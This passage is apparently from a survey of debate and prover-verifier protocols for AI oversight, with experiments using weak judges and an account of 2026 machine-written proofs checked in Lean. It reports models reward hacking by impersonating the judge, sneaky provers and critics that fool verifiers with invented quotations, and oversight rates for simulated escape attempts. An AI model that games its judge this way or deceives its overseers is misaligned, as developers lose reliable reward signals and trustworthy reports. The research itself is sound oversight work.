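3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which subclaims count as true, and hence whether the current claim does. The outcome is 1 or 0. If Alice declared "too low", she receives the outcome minus Bob's earlier probability. If she declared "too high", she receives the opposite amount.
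4. Alice chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues.

At the bottom, a person's judgement replaces the draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 at the bottom.

Under this protocol, Alice defends Barnes and Christiano's example, the false claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and asserting that none contains a factor. Bob answers that exactly one range does, counting only the smaller factor, and gives each range a 1/10 probability of being that one. His estimates are consistent with his verdict on the main claim, and Alice cannot gain an advantage because she has no idea where he is wrong.

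Suppose a dishonest Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.2. If his estimates for the subclaims imply that the claim is true, Alice collects the difference. To avoid this, he has to underrate some subclaims as well, and Alice then moves the debate to the one he underrates most.

Whether this catches Bob depends on how stable the breakdown into subclaims is. A breakdown is ρ-stable if shifting each subclaim's probability by at most ε can shift the claim's probability by at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. To hide an error of 0.8, Bob must be wrong by at least 0.2 about some study, and since the stakes are now four times as high, he loses as much as he would have for the original error. If the claim instead required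 99 subclaims all to be true, he could hide the same error by being wrong by about 0.008 on each.

For a debate of d rounds, an honest Alice who has a stable breakdown, and can answer every subclaim in it, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against any Alice, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob is large enough. Together these bounds make correct answers the more profitable ones. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for any chosen ε, provided that suitable breakdowns exist for nearly all questions.

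Stability is necessary only for true claims to win. An honest Alice loses if she has no stable argument, and a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable one. This is an obvious problem for long mathematical proofs, because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

The price of Bob's estimates is a more serious objection. His size is bounded by a constant times

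q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each unit of size may include a consultation of Alice. Ten subclaims per round already give a factor of about a billion, and the 99 studies of a modest literature review would give more than 10^89. The rewards are also small. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, an honest Alice earns about one part in 4.2 million, and η has to be smaller still. Moreover, the proof constructs Bob by a training procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody has. It establishes that a good enough Bob exists, but ordinary training may not find him.

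The main theorem in the first version was wrong. It defined stability by conditional probabilities, where one subclaim's probability may depend on the truth of others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

### Sampling where the argument is weak

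In October 2026 the three of them and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random to examine. He doesn't need to estimate anything.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so checking one of them at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 percent, of finding a false entry. If she had said 50 of 99, a single false entry would be enough to remove the majority, and a random check of the 50 would find it only 2 percent of the time. The rules make Alice lose immediately if her argument is that fragile.

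The general rule gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has total weight at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the stability parameter ρ. In the example, each of the 66 studies gets weight 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, about 3.9. If 99 subclaims must all be true, each needs weight 1, and ρ is 99. Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false entries have total weight at least 1, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

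After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the claim. Running about 4,700 debates therefore catches a false claim with 99 percent probability, with one human judgement per debate. By comparison, the full tree of a claim with 99 subclaims at every level would have 9.5 billion endpoints over five rounds.

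This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the estimator's held only on average. Honest play is also best for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The protocol is still restricted to stable arguments, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better while human judgement stays a black box. If the tree's endpoints are all different questions, the judge and an honest Bob together must consult the oracle a number of times proportional to ρ^d. The 2023 protocol's single human judgement is consistent with this bound because the bound also counts the judgements that Bob predicts for himself. Getting below it would take some knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can "read the code" of human judgement as IP = PSPACE would require.

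### One prover may be enough

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that training may not produce such a pair. It proposes using a single prover instead, restricted to results that hold even if some of the oracle's answers are wrong. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

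The prover writes down all the questions and answers and commits to the list with a hash tree. A cryptographic argument like Kilian's shows that the instructions, applied to these answers, give the claimed result. The argument treats the answers as plain data, so it doesn't require a description of how the oracle works. The verifier opens a few random entries and puts those questions to people. Suppose the list has a million judgements and the result still holds when up to 1 percent of them are wrong. If more than 1 percent are wrong, 500 random checks miss all the errors with probability under 0.7 percent. In general, if the result tolerates a fraction ε of errors, about 1/ε judgements are enough, however long the computation.

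Another protocol in the same paper covers fragile computations with one query, but its oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. One can extend a database to such a polynomial, but not human judgement, because a person can't answer a question that lies between two real ones.

Robustness is a stricter requirement than a low ρ, and the verifier must know the whole computation at the start. But the prover has no opponent that might collude with it or fail to keep up. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

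### Judges who err in the same direction

Majority voting reduces random errors but amplifies errors that most people share. If each person has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a step, independently of the others, the majority of 101 people is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If the chance is 60 percent, because most people overlook the same subtle flaw, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

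In the protocol for varying answers, the judge's survey measures what people believe, so a prover who correctly predicts their mistake wins and an opponent who points it out loses. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed as an open problem whether debate could tolerate an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions. Robust computations give a partial answer, since the result stands whichever answers are wrong, as long as the prover's false entries and people's mistakes together stay below the fraction ε.

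That condition is hardest to meet when the prover also chooses the plan. People may misjudge only one question in 1,000 overall, but a prover that can identify those questions can propose a line of reasoning made up mostly of them. The prover could, for example, favour studies with a statistical error that readers rarely notice in the review of caffeine and learning that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use as an example. Fixing the instructions and the list of studies before the prover starts would remove much of this freedom. But it would also rule out the more ambitious use, in which a person asks only whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves the plan to the AI.

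## Experiments with trained provers and weak judges, 2021 to 2026

A soundness proof requires a verifier that someone can analyse. Sum-check catches nearly every false claim because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a randomly chosen point. Nobody knows a comparable fact about a neural network that reads arguments, so researchers can only measure how often the network errs on a sample of questions, against the provers they trained.

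A judge's error rate on a test is an average, which guarantees much less than a soundness bound. Suppose a judge accepts 1 percent of the false claims in a test. Its errors may all concern one kind of question, on which it is wrong every time, and a prover that discovers this can exploit it. A soundness error of 1 percent means that the verifier accepts any given false claim with probability at most 1 percent, whatever the prover does, even if the prover has studied the verifier.

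### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, combine the two kinds of guarantee. Their verifier is an ordinary program with a proven soundness error s for every input and every prover, and they train only the prover. Since training can't ensure success on every question, they measure the model's verifiability, the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer to a question drawn from a fixed distribution. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. Its verifiability may fall sharply on unfamiliar questions, but the verifier still rejects a wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s.

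The test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of multipliers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the sum, so none can be larger than 6. No proof can therefore make the verifier accept a wrong answer, which means the soundness error is 0.

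Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

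The first model is right most often, but its user cannot tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The last model gives a correct answer without a valid proof about 2.6 percent of the time, but the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own proofs and learned only from those that the verifier accepted. This method needs no correct proofs to imitate, but the model must already succeed sometimes. It also took four million training steps instead of 100,000. Amit and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, is a version of this method.

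The approach needs a sound verifier for each task, and so far also a separate model for each.

### Training the verifier too

In 2021 Cem Anil and co-authors proposed training both the prover and the verifier, in what they called a prover-verifier game. The prover sends one message and tries to get its claim accepted, while the verifier tries to reach the right verdict. They hoped that the verifier would accept only good proofs at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and this held under their restrictions on the players' strategies. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that without those restrictions an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

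Hammond and Adam-Day apply the classical definition to trained networks. A valid system needs completeness with the trained prover and soundness against any prover, and the two error probabilities must add up to less than 1.

To make the equilibria match this definition, they score both players on the worst case. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest error probability on any true claim, and W₀ its highest on any false claim. The verifier minimizes W₁ + W₀. The prover minimizes W₁ − W₀, so it gains whenever the verifier accepts, whether the claim is true or false. The verifier commits to its strategy first, and the prover adapts to it. If the problem has a valid proof system, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid systems.

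Finding such an equilibrium is difficult because ordinary training minimizes the average error. A verifier that always fails on one claim in 10,000 has an average error of 0.01 percent and a worst-case error of 100 percent. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the claims the verifier handles worst, but this works only if the adversary can find them.

Their first experiment used small networks and pairs of graphs with about ten vertices. A verifier that could query one prover learned to recognize isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. It can do this by picking a vertex in one graph and querying the prover for the matching vertex in the other. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the problem alone but large enough to learn how to use the prover.

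In the second, harder experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a Python program met its description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case error. But the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs, because its training kept only the runs in which its verdict was right. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose considerably, so part of the 11 percent gain came from a poorly trained baseline. They warn that methods like theirs do not yet guarantee safety.

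Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied Anil's idea to larger language models and tested the results on people. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The helpful prover's accuracy rose during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but, unlike the verifier, worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

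Other researchers have narrowed what the verifier must learn. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into an easily checked form. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a guarantee between average-case and worst-case. Its learned verifiers can withstand any chain of reasoning, however deceptive, as long as the problems come from a fixed distribution.

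### Debates before weaker judges

The MNIST judge of 2018 saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, and in early debates between language models the judge also lacked information that the debaters had. Akbir Khan and co-authors (2024) let models quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Zachary Kenton and co-authors (2024) included mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, but they did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's study may therefore have come from the quotations.

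Neither advantage requires training the debaters, but training can help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested models on 433 reading questions. The initial debater won 31 percent of its rounds against other versions of itself, and the fully trained one won 67 percent. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the judge's accuracy rose with training in debate but not in consultancy.

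Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to problems that the judge can read in full, with newer models. One model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed, while the consultancy baseline had no critic. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The percentages in the table are the shares of problems each model solves alone.

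| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters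 more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge must be above some threshold of capability.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same. Adding rebuttals to a single critique made no measurable difference.

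Debate also helped people in a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy under consultancy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting produced a larger gain, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

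Carro and colleagues also asked people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 percent before the debate to 58.4 percent after it, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people applied what they learned from the debate to the related claim.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did not significantly improve group accuracy. When the models on a panel were all alike and discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

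### Training against a judge that never changes

The judges in these debates evaluated answers, but if a judge's verdicts also serve as rewards, training pushes the model toward whatever the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with rewards from a judge model that had no reference answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 percent. The judge therefore accepted at least 65 percent of wrong answers at the start and at least 92 percent at the end, even if it accepted every correct one.

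In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that score and soon passed it.

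In the baseline, the model writes a solution, and its reward is the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which sees the solution, writes a short critique and receives the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where a program rewarded correct answers directly.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent in the baseline, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became less reliable after the peak, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Without reference answers, a developer would not know when to stop the baseline training.

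The baseline model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks after 30 percent of the training, and almost all did after 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Experiments with a fifth of the training data suggested that learning to fool the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A low average error before training is therefore a poor guide to the error afterwards.

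The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned it votes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a related experiment with another pair of models, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver's accuracy rose.

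In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for recognizing whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A prover with the right answer may therefore still fail to convince a weak judge.

### Larger gaps in strength

The gap in the mathematics experiment was modest: the solver reached about 75 percent accuracy, and the judge alone reached 67 percent. To widen it, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to fool the judge sooner. One critique slowed this down, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the normal judge with a critique alone, although the rebuttal had not helped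 the normal judge.

The solutions improved, but the debaters did not learn to argue honestly. The critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and capital letters.

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings like those in chess to estimate how often oversight succeeds across larger gaps in capability. The analysis allows for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. In chess, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 percent in finding backdoors in code and 9.4 percent in simulated attempts to escape control. All four rates fell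 further as the overseen system became stronger.

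## Machine-written proofs too long to read, 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems began to prove famous conjectures faster than people could read the proofs. On September 8, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that the equations can break down in finite time for a smooth fluid starting at rest under a suitable force. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

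The 722 manuscripts that include the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed on October 6. They cover 372 families of problems, and about 42 percent of the families came with Lean proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang-Mills theory exists as a mathematical object. Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof has 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean.

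The longest proof came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. Working with the company's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

### What experts could follow

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read "without AI help". It named earlier results without explaining why they applied. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for the completeness and soundness of the paper's central gadget, and Astra assembled these from claims scattered throughout the text. Aaronson thought almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs in the release.

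Readers of the Navier-Stokes paper had similar trouble. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He and other mathematicians still believed the result, because the Lean code had compiled.

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error, withdrew two others that depended on it, and repaired 14 more, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. He thinks people would have found many more errors by then if the model's own checking were poor, because many mathematicians would love to find one. This is some evidence of quality, but it is weaker for papers that hardly anyone can read.

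### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a program, and the statement describes what the program must produce. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes the pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). Lean confirms that the first entry of the new pair proves B and the second proves A. If the program returned (a, b) instead, Lean would reject it. A proof that something holds for every number n is a program that takes any n and returns a proof for that n.

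People and AI systems write Lean proofs with many abbreviations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes the two programs that process them. A large one, the elaborator, expands the abbreviations into a minimal language, and a small one, the kernel, then checks every step. If a faulty elaborator produces a bad proof, the kernel will reject it.

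The kernel has had bugs, so programmers have written independent versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

On November 12 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean":

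1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so the prover could not choose a convenient version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an isolated computer rebuilt the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof byte for byte.

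A separate tool confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. Among the independent checkers, nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

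Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof one day after the release. By comparison, twelve human referees spent four years on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99%" sure.

### Reading every step or sampling

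A PCP check of a mathematical proof would start from a complete formal proof, as a Lean check does. Lean's kernel reads every step, so a false statement can pass only if the kernel or the machine running it is faulty. A PCP verifier would read only samples of a rewritten proof, and would have a small chance of missing an error. Any flaw in the kernel's rules would also affect the PCP check, because the rewritten proof shows only that those rules accept the original.

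The PCP verifier reads far less of the proof, but this saves little time when a full reading takes three minutes, and the prover has to do much more work. The exported Riemann proof has about 4.9 × 10^11 bits. If a quasi-linear construction lengthens a proof by a factor of (log n)³, ignoring constants, the checkable version would be about 59,000 times as long and fill 3.6 million gigabytes. One computer can read the original many thousands of times with the effort it takes to write the checkable version once. People who have the full Lean proof can also shorten and reuse it.

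Sampling is attractive when the checker cannot store 61.5 billion bytes, or when the prover wants to keep the proof secret. Cryptographic arguments based on hash functions or elliptic curves suit both situations. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, which turns a Lean proof into a short zero-knowledge proof that the theorem holds. It could handle only about one in seven of Mathlib's theorems. A laboratory could use a stronger version to show that it had a proof without publishing it, if it considered the proof dangerous. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, also lists a kernel written in Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That kernel still reads every step, and the comparison gives no time for it on Mathlib.

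### A paper and its code

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof has two versions, a paper for people to read and code that Lean checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares passages from the two and finds that they prove different things. For example, a lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the data, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires the first m + 5.

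The difference comes from a sum over all pairs of whole numbers, which is finite only if its terms shrink fast enough. Terms that shrink like the inverse square of the distance from the origin don't shrink quite fast enough. The paper uses inverse third powers, while the code uses inverse fourth powers, which require an extra derivative. In another passage, about the fluid's pressure, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

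Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, which the Lean code establishes. They say the code does not certify the paper's own argument, which therefore needs ordinary review. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Such mismatches arise easily because an AI system translating a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and this test does not reward preserving the original reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only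 that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was right.

The researchers also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can translate all such texts faithfully. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two suspicious passages, it found each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

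### Is it the right statement?

A wrong formal statement does more damage, because Lean can then certify a proof of the wrong theorem. The repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that its own version of the Yang-Mills problem has this flaw. A two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement, so a prover could prove it without proving anything about the real theory. Until September 2026, one of the conditions was also contradictory, so no theory could have met it and Lean would have accepted a proof that Yang-Mills theory doesn't exist.

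Problems that require an answer as well as a proof leave another loophole. If the problem is to find the numbers with a certain property, a prover can answer "the numbers with that property" and supply a valid proof. The documentation of *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, therefore warns that a checked answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

OpenAI asked five physicists, led by David Gross, to compare the Lean formalization of its Yang-Mills proof with the problem. On November 10 they said they were satisfied. Mint reported that they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. This division of work was sensible, since people are needed to judge what a statement means and Lean's kernel can check the steps.

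Despite their verdict, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not establish the kind of existence the prize problem asks for. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other methods establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, but not that the limit is unique. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for example, one can pick terms that converge to 0 or terms that converge to 1.

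The paper that accompanies the proof acknowledges that it does not establish a unique limit in infinite volume, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. But Jaffe himself sat on the committee. The disagreement is about what the problem requires, which a proof checker cannot settle.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier to judge because its statement takes one line and uses definitions that specialists had already examined. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement were too weak to capture the hypothesis, this test should fail.

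### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians complain that a checked proof may teach them nothing. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understood it yet. James Maynard of Oxford said that the aim of work on the Navier-Stokes problem had always been to gain the understanding behind the answer as well as the answer itself.

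One reply is that understanding can come later, and a Lean proof makes the work safer because a program can check every revision. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the Riemann proof, written with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the 76,000-line version and is writing an explanation for mathematicians with help from several AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a draft dated November 22 has 265 pages and leaves several intermediate results unexplained.

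Some explanations have turned out to be far shorter than the proofs. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could condense the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Non-experts may still not understand the half-page version, but his claim suggests that at least some of these proofs contain ideas people can grasp.

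Xie looked for reusable ideas in 38 of the October families and used a lemma from one of them to extend its lower bound for circuits of depth three to every fixed depth. This answers the complaint better than a summary would, because Xie used an idea from a machine-written proof in a new result. But the survey relied on AI systems to read the manuscripts and did not verify the proofs.

Terence Tao says the remaining work is hard partly because a Lean file records only the steps that worked. A mathematician who spends months on a proof also learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this knowledge, which Tao calls the "penumbra", ends up in the paper.

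### Verified software

This complaint matters less for software, because users rarely need to understand a proof that a program works. But the proof does have to establish the right statement. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it. AI systems may soon make the proof cheap, but someone still has to write a specification, a formal description of what the program should do.

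Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose one requires a sorting program to return its output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. A web browser or a bank's payment system needs many more such conditions. Cade Metz writes in the New York Times that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. An attack that relies on something the specification leaves out, such as how long a calculation takes, can succeed against a fully verified program.

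The specification is easier to obtain when the task is to translate an existing program, because the new version only has to behave like the old one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project that automatically generated specifications for 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proofs. AI models produced verified translations of 97 percent of them without help, and of nearly all the rest after people had solved six of the hardest. A translation that meets such a specification also reproduces any mistakes in the original.
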